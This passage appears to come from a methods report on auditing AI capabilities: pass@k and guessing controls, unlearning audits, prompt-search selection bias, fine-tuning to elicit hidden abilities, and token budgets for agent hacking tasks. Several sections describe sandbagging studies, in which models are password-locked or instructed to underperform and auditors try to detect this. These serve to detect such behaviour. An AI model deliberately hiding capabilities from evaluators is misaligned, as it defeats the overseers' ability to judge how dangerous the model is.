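| 4 options | 25% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 30 values | 3.3% | 24% | 98.7% | over 99.9% |
| Whole numbers from 0 to 999 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 12% | 64% |

Real models do not guess evenly, so these figures are only a starting point, and an audit still needs a control. A model that often guesses round numbers will do better when the answers are round, while one that always picks the same letter on multiple-choice questions will never improve with more attempts.

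The last case helps explain an odd result on WMDP. The NPO model's score stayed at 26% for every k and every combination of temperature and top-p. Guessing at random on each attempt would have raised it to 90% by the eighth. When answers are marked right or wrong, leak@k can stay flat only if the model gets each question right every time or wrong every time. A model that chose one letter for each question without knowing the answer, and never changed it, would score about 26%.

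Reisizadeh and colleagues then added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer". The NPO model chose it 94.2% of the time, compared with 12.4% for the original model. When they removed the options and asked for a written answer, the NPO model often produced gibberish or strings of symbols. One reply drifted from a question about contaminated peanuts to an instruction to write a product description for a kitchen appliance. Another language model, used as a judge, detected no leakage in such text.

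The paper describes this both as over-forgetting and as evidence that NPO had effectively removed the knowledge. The second conclusion is too strong, because a model that can't write a coherent answer will score zero whether or not it still has the knowledge.

Multiple choice can also miss knowledge. In one example from the study, a model that had undergone unlearning with another method, RMU, chose the wrong letter but revealed sensitive information in its explanation. A more useful test would ask for a written answer long or specific enough that a guess is unlikely to be right. If the audit has to use multiple choice, the average score per attempt is more informative than the chance of at least one success, because blind guessing averages 25% however many attempts the auditor makes.

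### The dispute over large k in mathematics

Researchers who study mathematical reasoning have argued since 2025 about whether success after hundreds of attempts shows ability. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, where a program determined which answers were rewarded.

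The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. For example, training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on olympiad-level mathematics from 10.2% to 28.3% but lowered its pass@256 from 69.1% to 63.9%. With 128 attempts on the Minerva benchmark, a larger base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made existing abilities easier to reach but added no new ones, and that it made some problems harder to solve.

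This conclusion depends on counting rare successes as ability, so the researchers checked whether those successes were lucky guesses. They read the written reasoning on problems that a model solved in less than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of its 25. For AIME 2024, a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, they first removed problems that the model sometimes got right without any reasoning, which left 18 of the 30. The base model had valid solutions to five of six hard problems, not counting an ambiguous one, and the trained model to four of six.

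They found the same pattern on programming tasks, where guessing is much harder because a program must pass a set of tests. This is probably their best evidence against luck. Their reading of AIME solutions is weaker evidence because five out of six is consistent with a true share anywhere from 36% to almost 100%.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replied that pass@k gives base models credit for right answers reached by bad reasoning. In one case, a base model wrongly assumed that a rhombus was a square and still got the correct answer, 480. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the final answer are correct.

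Researchers compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning, using five mathematics benchmarks and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. When only final answers counted, the base model again caught up with enough attempts. Another language model then checked the reasoning in each solution three times. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because its problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The trained model's advantage was small on two easier benchmarks, and it showed no improvement on Minerva, which has many physics problems.

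The judge is the weak point of this reply. Wen and colleagues inspected some difficult cases by hand and tried counting a solution as valid if it passed at least one of three checks, most of them or all of them. But they told the judge to treat missing steps as errors, so if base models write shorter solutions, the judge may have rejected some that were correct but brief. The study also covers only one pair of models, so it does not refute the hand-checked results that Yue and colleagues reported for other models.

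Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries*, use an extreme example to argue against allowing a large number of attempts (k). On a set of probability problems whose test answers took only 30 different values, a base model solved every problem within 8,192 attempts, but so would random guessing. The paper proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of attempts succeed. Averaged over five kinds of problem, the base model succeeded on at least 20% of attempts for 14.9% of problems, and a trained version did so for 22.7%. At a threshold of 80%, the figures were 1.1% and 12.0%.

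A reliability threshold would hide what many audits look for, though it makes sense for choosing a model to help with homework. A program that breaks into a computer once in a thousand attempts is dangerous if the attacker can recognise the success, and picking characters at random would almost never produce such a program. Random guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so it would pass a 20% threshold. It is more useful to compare a model's success rate with that of a model that lacks the ability, whose rate may be far above or far below any fixed threshold.

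Research in 2026 has shifted to individual problems. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that training loses rare correct answers because they seldom appear among the sampled attempts. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, a training group of eight attempts contains no success 92% of the time. Meanwhile, training on easier problems can make the rare solution too unlikely to turn up in sampling.

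Zhou also sorts problems with one set of base-model samples and measures success with another. If a researcher instead picks problems because the base model happened to solve them, and then scores those same attempts, the model's lucky successes count twice in its favour. An auditor who retests only the tasks on which an unlearned model succeeded can make the same mistake.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a falling average can hide new abilities. During training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had never solved in 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. However, a base model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem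 on each attempt would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time, so some of the apparently new abilities may have been rare ones that training made more common.

The dispute remains open. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) lists research on both sides, including an argument that longer training keeps the trained model ahead. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains at both k = 1 and k = 256 when a teacher model helps with the hardest problems. It calls pass@256 an "empirical proxy" for the limit of a model's ability, which seems about right. A success at k = 256 is good evidence of ability if the answer is hard to guess, but with only 30 possible answers, a model could easily succeed by guessing.

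### Controls to run at the same k

The most important control is a comparable model that was never trained on the knowledge. It should answer the same questions with the same prompts, decoding settings, token limit and number of attempts, and the same grader should mark its answers. If the auditor gave the unlearned model 128 attempts and the control one, the TOFU figures for BLUR-NPO would be 55.2% and 16.9%, which would wrongly suggest that the unlearned model had retained a lot of knowledge.

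Retraining a large commercial model without the material is usually too expensive. Auditors may be able to use an older model of similar ability instead, if its training ended before the facts became public. They can also mark the model's answers against the key for a different question of the same type, for example by comparing its guesses about one author's birthplace with another author's birthplace. This requires no extra sampling and shows how often common guesses happen to be right, but it doesn't account for hints in the question itself, such as a name that suggests a country.

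The auditor also needs to test the original model, from before the unlearning. If that model also scores poorly, the questions or the grader may be at fault, and a low score after unlearning is little evidence that the unlearning worked. Even the original TOFU model, which was trained on facts about the authors, passed only 28.8% of the time with one answer.

The auditor should include questions that the unlearned model is still supposed to be able to answer, some of them on closely related subjects, to detect broken answering. Offering a "don't know" option and reading a sample of failures would help distinguish refusals, nonsense and ordinary mistakes. These checks matter most when the score is flat or far below the control's.

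Reviewers of the successful answers should not know which model wrote each one, and they should read any reasoning that came with it. The auditor can then rerun the questions that produced surprising successes, with fresh samples from both the unlearned model and the control. Lucky guesses should come up about equally often in both, so a correct answer that keeps appearing more often in the unlearned model suggests that it remembers the fact.

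## Searching over prompts, and fine-tuning when prompts fail

Repeating a prompt helps only if the model has a reasonable chance of succeeding with it. Suppose a model answers a plainly worded question correctly once in a million attempts, but three times in ten when the question has a different introduction. An auditor who repeats the plain version 10,000 times has a 1% chance of seeing a correct answer, compared with a 97% chance from ten attempts with the different introduction.

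The auditor usually doesn't know which wording will work. Suppose one wording in 50 gives the model a 30% chance of success per attempt and the others never work. The table compares three ways to use 200 attempts on one task.

| Wordings, picked at random | Attempts with each | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2% |
| 20 | 10 | 32% |
| 200 | 1 | 70% |

The average chance per attempt is 0.6% in all three rows. Spreading the attempts helps because the chance that k attempts all fail, (1 − p)^k, is a convex function of p, so its average over many wordings is at least its value at the average p. An auditor with good reason to expect one wording to work best should still use it more than the others.

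*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of rewording ordinary questions. Four models answered about 400 factual and mathematical questions in seven equivalent wordings, five times per wording. Using five different wordings for five attempts, instead of repeating one wording, raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the questions. It lowered the chance that all five attempts succeeded by 0.5 to 11.3 points. The wordings differed only in structure and style. An auditor can also add background, a role or worked examples, which may make a larger difference.

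A new wording can't supply a fact the model never learned. On short factual questions where Llama 3.1 8B was right only about 1% of the time, answers varied no more across wordings than across repeated samples. *The Wording Effect* (2026) found that models lost correct answers through rephrasing more often than they gained them. Accuracy across valid phrasings of the same problems spanned 74.7 points on average, but that span isn't the typical difference between two phrasings, because adding phrasings can only widen it.

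If an auditor tries 200 randomly picked wordings once each and all of them fail, the 95% upper limit on the average p over such wordings is 1.5%, so one wording in 70 could still work every time. To say anything about successful wordings rarer than that, the auditor has to extrapolate, as Jones and colleagues do when they forecast over a distribution of queries.

### Any prompt or the best prompt

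An auditor who tries many prompts can measure two different things. One is the chance that at least one of m prompts succeeds on a given task. With s samples of each prompt, this is

1 − (1 − p₁)^s × (1 − p₂)^s × … × (1 − p_m)^s,

where p₁ is the chance of success per attempt with the first prompt, and so on. The other is how often the single best prompt succeeds on new tasks. To measure that, the auditor chooses a prompt on one set of tasks and scores it on another.

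The two measures can differ widely. Suppose an auditor has ten prompts and 100 tasks, and each prompt always solves ten tasks that no other prompt solves. Every task then has a prompt that solves it, so the first measure is 100%, but the second is only 10% because no single prompt solves more than ten tasks. The first measure is relevant to someone who works on one problem, tries every prompt and can recognise a correct answer, and the second to someone who copies a prompt from the internet and uses it on a problem of their own.

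A prompt that does better on average can still fail on tasks that the old one solved. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) compared the answers to individual questions before and after automated prompt optimisation. On a set of legal questions about hearsay, the number of correct answers changed by one, yet between 27% and 35% of the answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. An auditor who wants to know what a model can do with at least one prompt should therefore keep the successes from every prompt, including rejected prompts.

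### How picking the best prompt inflates its score

Suppose an auditor tries 20 prompts on 50 tasks, with one attempt per task, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 10%. By luck alone, the best prompt will solve 9.3 tasks on average, or about 19%. An auditor who reports that score has nearly doubled the model's apparent ability without finding a better prompt. With 100 equally good prompts, the best score would average 22%. With 20 prompts and 500 tasks, it would average just under 13%. These figures assume that the prompts succeed independently. If they tend to succeed on the same tasks, the best score is inflated less.

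*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula. Leaving aside errors that affect all candidates equally, the best-scoring candidate overstates its true quality by an average of

(1 − h²) × σ × κ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of one standard normal draw per candidate, which is about 1.87 for 20 candidates. In the example, h² is zero and σ is 4.2 points, so the formula gives an overstatement of 7.9 points. This is slightly too low because the scores are not quite normally distributed.

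If the prompts' true accuracy did vary, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points, σ would be 6 points and h² would be a half. The best prompt would then score about 11 points above the average, but only half of that lead would reflect higher true accuracy.

The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of tasks and score it on a separate set. In the first example, the chosen prompt would then average 10%. This removes a bias that comes entirely from using the same results to choose the prompt and to report its score. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that the usual cause in machine learning, a model memorising the tasks, doesn't apply here because the model's weights stay fixed during the search.

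The never-trained control needs a separate search over as many prompts as the unlearned model gets, just as it needs the same number of attempts. If the auditor tries 20 prompts on the unlearned model and only one on the control, the unlearned model could seem more than 8 points better even when the two are equally capable.

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) describes an optimiser that proposed 20 edits and accepted one. That edit raised the score on the selection tasks from 0.620 to 0.776, but the score on held-out tasks fell by 3.2 points. The paper also estimates that, in one search that scored nine prompts on 100 tasks, luck alone would typically raise the best score by 2.6 points even if no prompt were a real improvement, and would raise it by more than 4.6 points 5% of the time.

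Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied eleven open-weight models on mathematics and law questions, using 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens per search. When the best prompt was scored on the same tasks used to pick it, its score was on average 1 to 3 points above the researchers' reference value. Much of that gap is probably not selection bias, because the reference gives all the shortlisted prompts nearly equal weight, so a prompt that is truly better than the rest will also exceed it. A fairer comparison is with their tests that chose the prompt on some tasks and scored it on the rest, over repeated random splits. Those tests gave scores 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than scoring on the same tasks. Repeated splits also suit audits with few tasks, since every task is used for both choosing and scoring, though never in the same split.

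### Counting the queries

The number of queries in a search is prompts × samples × tasks. Trying 20 prompts with ten samples each on 50 tasks takes 10,000 queries, and scoring the best prompt ten times on each of 50 new tasks adds 500. The total costs about $32 for short answers at 0.3 cents each, but $105,000 for agent runs at $10 each. The model gets 200 attempts at each task in the search, so an auditor who describes it as "ten attempts per task" leaves out most of them.

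The same rule limits attackers. The patient individual described earlier could afford 100 attempts at a long task and was assumed to try 50 wordings, which leaves two attempts for each. An audit that imitates this person should divide its attempts similarly. If the auditor's software uses another model to write new prompts, calls to that model also cost money.

### What automated prompt search adds

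An automated prompt optimiser generates new instructions or worked examples, scores them on a set of tasks and keeps the best. Some also use the model's mistakes to revise the instructions.

*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on seven benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and medicine. Its two prompt optimisers ran 13 and 16 trials, with at most 100 validation tasks, and no search cost more than $10. If every trial used all the validation tasks, the larger search scored up to 1,600 answers. The final test used separate questions.

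Using the best of five prompting methods for each model raised accuracy by about 6 points on average. The smallest model gained the most, going from 47.8% to 60.4%, while o3 Mini, the only reasoning model in the study, gained 2.3 points. The researchers chose the best method by its test score, which might have inflated the gains, but the effect was small. Asking every model to reason step by step raised the average from 60.5% to 66.2%, close to the optimisers' 66.3%. Most recent models reason before they answer, so a step-by-step prompt would probably add less today.

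In a newer study, *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran six optimisers on eight models, using 559 chess puzzles for the search and another 559 for the test. The whole study cost about $800. Some combinations of model and optimiser improved, some stayed the same and some got worse. The starting prompt was a single sentence asking for the best move, so the results don't show whether an optimiser can beat a skilled human prompt writer.

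A prompt can also raise a score without improving how well the model plays. One of the eight models gave illegal moves 9% of the time, even though the prompt listed every legal move. Lesort and colleagues note that bad formatting can cause such errors and that better formatting instructions alone could raise scores. This is still useful to an audit, because it means some of the failures were not due to a lack of skill.

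Prompt search can change which model looks stronger. Rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks in the study by Aali and colleagues. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) also found large changes and recommends optimising prompts before comparing models, although it tried only two methods and did not repeat the searches. An auditor who compares an unlearned model with its original under one fixed prompt could therefore be measuring how well the prompt suits each model.

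None of these models had a known hidden ability. The gains come from getting ordinary models to reason, follow a format or imitate examples, so they are weak evidence about whether the same methods would work on a model that has learned to withhold an ability.

### Tests on models with known hidden abilities

Password-locked models provide a more direct test. Greenblatt and colleagues introduced them in 2024, mainly to test fine-tuning. They warned that the models were a poor test of prompting because the team had made no special effort to make them resist it.

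Fine-tuning on a single correct example often restored most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a whole solution. Training on one kind of problem often restored performance on other kinds that the researchers had locked.

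In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues compared more methods on ordinary password-locked models and on a second type that was harder to unlock. Their prompting methods included worked examples and prefilling, in which the tester supplies the first words of the model's answer. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, these methods recovered the hidden ability of the ordinary locked models. The same methods were somewhat less effective on the harder type but still worked well in combination. Activation steering, which alters the model's internal signals while it answers, failed.

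Programming ability was more difficult to recover. On the harder type of model, it returned only after fine-tuning on correct solutions or training the model not to refuse requests. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning where possible, training against refusals if good examples are unavailable, and a combination of prompting methods if the auditor can't train the model.

Later results are more mixed. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) instructed four open models to underperform, then tried to recover their accuracy on a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The fine-tuning column averages five runs with LoRA, a method that takes little compute and trains a small set of added weights.

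| Model | No elicitation | Prefilling | Five examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning on four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3% | 30.8% | 15.6% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 67.8% | 73.0% | 57.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% | 42.3% | 51.3% | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5% | 27.8% | 20.0% | 74.5% |

Five examples in the prompt nearly tripled Qwen's accuracy but lowered Mistral's to well below the 25% expected from guessing. An auditor who tried only that method would have reached opposite conclusions about the two models. Fine-tuning was the best of the three methods for the other models but not for Qwen, where results also varied widely between runs.

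Niyigaba and colleagues also tested models of both types from *The Elicitation Game*. On one ordinary password-locked model, five examples in the prompt gave 57.8% accuracy, while fine-tuning all the weights averaged 28.2%. On a model of the harder type, built from the same base model, the examples gave 26.8% and fine-tuning gave 58.4%. Fine-tuning on a handful of examples is therefore not always better than a good prompt, and an auditor with the resources for both should try both.

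### The sandbagging audit in detail

Unlike the researchers in the experiments above, the auditors in the game run by Taylor and colleagues did not know which models were hiding something. The table shows how confident the auditors were that each of the five models was sandbagging, first without and then with permission to train the models.

| Model | Truth | After 160 person-hours | After 80 more, with training |
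|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

A verdict counted as correct if the auditors put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for a sandbagging model, or at 50% or less for a harmless one. By that standard, they were right only about Oak in the first phase and only about Cedar and Maple in the second. Their final estimate was 49% for both Oak and Maple, which counted as wrong for Oak because it was sandbagging and right for Maple because it was harmless. The researchers think the auditors probably exaggerated their confidence to meet the thresholds.

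The auditors based most of their first-phase verdicts on prompting. They tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to underperform, and looked for surprising improvements. Harmless models often improved as much as the sandbagging ones, sometimes after prompts irrelevant to the task. Cedar improved less than Yew. The auditors concluded that Cedar was the only model fit for release.

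Selection bias probably made this worse. The auditors had to judge 21 combinations of model and task. Trying 16 prompts on each would make 336 comparisons, and about 17 would be significant at the usual 5% level even if no prompt had any effect. Taylor and colleagues report that the auditors struggled to run enough repeats to be confident in their results. Retesting the most suspicious cases on new questions would have removed some false alarms, but not those where a harmless model really did respond to a prompt.

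The auditors' expectations also misled them. The other team had padded Yew, a small model, to look larger, so the auditors expected more from it and read its ordinary failures as suspicious.

Training gave much clearer results. For each task they tested, the auditors trained the model on one correct solution written by a stronger model. Cedar's accuracy rose sharply, which revealed that it had been sandbagging. The auditors ran out of time before training Oak on the hacking puzzles, the only task where it underperformed. When the researchers ran that training after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 points, so one correct example was enough to fully restore both models' performance.

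But harmless models improved as well. Baobab gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions, so the auditors still believed it was sandbagging. The small model they used as a trusted reference also gained 10 points on one set of reasoning tasks. Removing any sandbagging was therefore easier than telling which models had done it. If the audit is meant to find out how dangerous a model could be, removing the sandbagging may be enough.

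### When fine-tuning reveals an ability and when it teaches one

A higher score after training can mean that the model already had the ability, or that the training taught it something. Oak's results show signs of both. The password raised Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by 13 points, but training on one solution raised it by 35. Removing the lock can't alone explain the extra improvement, so the example may have taught Oak a better approach or brought out ability that the password did not.

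Noughts and crosses was a clear case of teaching. The models played against a program that always made the same move in a given position. After training on one successful game, a model could repeat the moves from that game and succeed every time, and most models reached nearly 100%.

The fewer facts the training examples contain, the more likely it is that fine-tuning revealed knowledge the model already had. One solved problem can teach a model to write its answers in the right format or to check its work, but it can't contain the answers to hundreds of unrelated questions. If a model trained on one chemistry question then answers many others correctly, it almost certainly knew the answers already. If it was trained on ten thousand chemistry examples, it is much more likely to have learned the answers from them.

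An auditor can make this test stricter by training on some topics and testing on others. Recovery on the untrained topics is good evidence that the model already had the ability, but a lack of recovery is weaker evidence that the model lacks it. After training on a science question, the sandbagging model Cedar improved by 17 points on hacking puzzles and 41 points on noughts and crosses. Oak, the other sandbagging model, withheld only one skill and barely improved on any task except the one in the training example.

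The auditor should also give the same training to a control, a comparable model that lacks the hidden ability. If both improve by 10 points, the training probably taught them something or fixed a formatting problem they shared. If the audited model improves by 40 and the control by 10, most of the difference is probably recovered ability. The auditor should also use the same method to choose when to stop training each model. In the sandbagging game, the auditors trained for many rounds and kept the version that improved most on the evaluation, which can inflate a score just as choosing the best of many prompts can.

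The purpose of the audit determines how much it matters whether training revealed a skill or taught it. Someone with the model's weights can use the skill either way, so the auditor only needs to know how much training it took. For people who can only send prompts, the score after training is at best a rough ceiling on what they can get the model to do. The distinction matters most for what Redwood Research calls generalization-bounding elicitation, because a model could not have used a skill of its own accord if it learned that skill only during the audit.

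### When good examples are unavailable

This fine-tuning requires correct solutions, which the auditor may not have. That is most likely when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people and models that could write the solutions. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on solutions from a weaker model, many of them wrong. The locked models outperformed the weaker model, but often remained far below their own performance with the password, no matter how many examples they were trained on.

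Taylor and colleagues also note that examples from another model can disrupt how a reasoning model works through a problem, which may lower its score, and that it may be impossible to write a reference answer for open-ended work such as research. Training against refusals needs no correct solutions to the evaluation tasks, but in their game it raised no model's performance and usually lowered it. They add that studies with better results often used training requests much closer to the evaluation.

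Reinforcement learning can work without example answers, but it needs a way to grade the model's answers and some successful ones to reward. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning failed to restore the hidden abilities of some locked test models, although training on good examples quickly restored them.

A real suppressed capability may also take more examples to restore than a password-locked one. Greenblatt and colleagues usually added the lock to a finished model. In a small experiment with simple artificial functions, they also trained models with the lock from the start, and these needed two to four times as many examples to recover. An auditor who sees no improvement after one example should therefore try several before treating the result as evidence that the ability is absent.

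## Setting the budget for long agent tasks

Suppose three agents each have 10 million tokens to break into a test server, and all three fail. The first had found two of the three passwords it needed when it ran out of tokens. The second never understood how the server worked. The third had the skills to break in but used up its tokens on pointless scans. All three score zero. A larger budget would probably help only the first agent, but the auditor can't identify it without reading the transcripts or letting the runs continue.

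Token budgets are also easy to misread. The agent's software usually sends the model the whole history of the run at every step, so an agent that takes 100 steps with a history of 100,000 tokens reads 10 million tokens, even if it writes very little. Some researchers don't count this repeated text, which providers store in a cache. In one experiment described below, a session used 100 million tokens with cached text included, but only about 3 million without it. Two audits with a "10-million-token limit" can therefore allow very different amounts of work.

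Limits on steps, hours or money can also end a run. So can filling the context window, the most text a model can read at once, unless the software replaces older steps with a summary (context compaction).

### Seven benchmarks at larger budgets

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (June 2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI reported how much a larger budget helps on different kinds of task. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks and added AISI's earlier results on two hacking benchmarks. The study covers 12 models in total, the newest from April 2026.

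Each model did five runs of every task. On the five main benchmarks, it did five runs with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five without. The software compacted the context at 130,000 tokens and accepted up to 999 submissions per run. It ended a run early if another model judged at least three submissions in a row to be equivalent. The token caps ranged from 5 million to 100 million, and the highest was for The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

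The table compares each cap with the budget that evaluators usually allow. For the two software benchmarks, the researchers estimated the usual budget from published limits on time or steps.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
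| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The study's two large gains (11.7 ± 11.0 and 11.9 ± 10.4 points) are uncertain, and FrontierMath had only 12 tasks.

The gains were small for different reasons. On SWE-Bench Pro, the usual budget was already large, and the researchers slightly less than doubled it. On HealthBench they raised it about 600-fold, but almost every run ended because the model kept repeating its answer, and at most 0.5% of runs used all their tokens. The models ran out of new answers under this set-up, so the result is weak evidence of what 10 million tokens of medical work could achieve.

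The TerminalBench figure probably understates what ordinary evaluations miss. The 7.3 million tokens correspond to the benchmark's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, but the median limit is 15 minutes. *More compute, more capability*, AISI's summary of this research, uses a lower starting point and reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

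### Repeated submissions and correctness feedback

Most benchmarks accept only one answer per run. McFadyen and colleagues let the models continue after their first submission and counted a run as successful if any submission was correct. For HealthBench, which gives partial credit, they counted a score above the median as correct. The next table shows how many percentage points the later submissions added.

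| Benchmark | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Feedback had a statistically significant effect on eventual success only for Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. The models made 90% of their gain within three submissions on FrontierMath and HealthBench, but needed 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam.

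A model that is told "incorrect" after each wrong answer can keep guessing until it is right. The researchers removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason, but some of the remaining answers may still be guessable. Without a control that lacks the knowledge, we can't tell how many of the 25.2 points came from luck. Grading errors probably account for few of them, since the automatic judge marked only one of 2,186 wrong answers as correct in a check against two stronger models.

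The gains without feedback, like pass@k, assume that someone can recognise the correct submission. When the researchers counted only the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, and they fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. This fits earlier findings, summarised in *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?* (2026), that models rarely correct themselves without an outside signal.

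The auditor should therefore give the agent feedback if the person the audit represents would have access to that feedback. The auditor should also count a whole run as one attempt, even if the agent submits several answers, because later answers depend on earlier ones.

### One long run or several short ones

An auditor can spend the same number of tokens on one long run (serial spending) or on several shorter, independent runs (parallel spending). Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of solving a task within 2 million tokens, 10% within 10 million and 25% within 50 million. The table shows three ways to spend 50 million tokens.

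| Runs | Tokens per run | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 million | 22% |
| 5 | 10 million | 41% |
| 1 | 50 million | 25% |

Very short runs end before the agent can make much progress, while very long runs may use most of their tokens on an approach that was never going to work.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one run at the full cap with ten runs at a tenth of the cap each. The ten short runs did better on average on all five benchmarks. Success rose from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench, but by only 2.8 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro and 6.3 on TerminalBench.

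The total token budget also affected whether ten short runs beat one long run. The short runs pulled ahead at about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam. On SWE-Bench Pro they needed a total of 23 to 30 million, because each run needed enough tokens to do useful work. Newer models tended to gain less from parallel runs. On FrontierMath, three of the six models did better with one long run.

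Grading errors may explain part of the HealthBench gain. In a check against stronger judges, the automatic judge scored 17% of answers at least 0.2 too high, on a scale that runs up to 1, and about as many too low. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out, which is true of an average but not of the best of ten runs, because picking the best favours answers whose scores are too high. If the errors were independent, at least one of ten answers would be scored at least 0.2 too high 84% of the time. The errors tended to occur on the same questions, so the real effect is probably smaller.

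In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) propose a way to find the best length for a run. They gave four coding agents 100 million tokens per session on 14 open-ended problems, where every submission received a numerical score, and converted the results to Elo ratings. A 400-point lead in Elo means 10-to-1 odds of winning. If one side makes n independent attempts and the other makes m, each attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the odds are n to m. Ten times as many independent attempts therefore give a lead of exactly 400 points.

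An agent that gains more than 400 points from a tenfold increase in tokens does better by continuing its session than by starting new ones. Several agents gained more than that early in a session. At the largest budgets, all four gained less than 400 points per tenfold increase on the pooled results, so further tokens would have been better used on new sessions.

For one agent on a shape-packing puzzle, this point came at 38 million tokens. The paper's rule divides the total budget by this number and rounds down, which gives two sessions for 100 million tokens, although the researchers say it predicts three. Three sessions worked best of the six splits they tested. They beat one long session by 264 Elo points and ten short ones by 355, which means they found the better solution about 82% and 89% of the time. An intermediate number of sessions also worked best on a second benchmark.

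Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent commits to an idea early and then finds it hard to abandon. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a similar case, in which Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, noticed at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

The turning point for a single task did not match the one for its whole benchmark, so the auditor has to measure it for each task. Many audits record only success or failure, not progress within a run. In that case, it is safer to test a few long runs and a larger number of medium ones than to rely on either alone.

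### AISI's results on hacking tasks

Hacking tasks provide some of the strongest evidence for large budgets. In tests AISI published with Irregular in March 2026, about 8% of AISI's tasks had no successful run until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study of seven models on two simulated networks, found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens and no sign of a plateau.

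Longer tasks tend to need more tokens. AISI compared the time human experts needed for 289 hacking and software tasks with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each one. This minimum grew roughly as the human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. If one-hour tasks take at least 3 million tokens, eight-hour tasks would take at least 13 to 24 million. This is a rough guide, because individual tasks varied widely and the data include only tasks that some agent solved.

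A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

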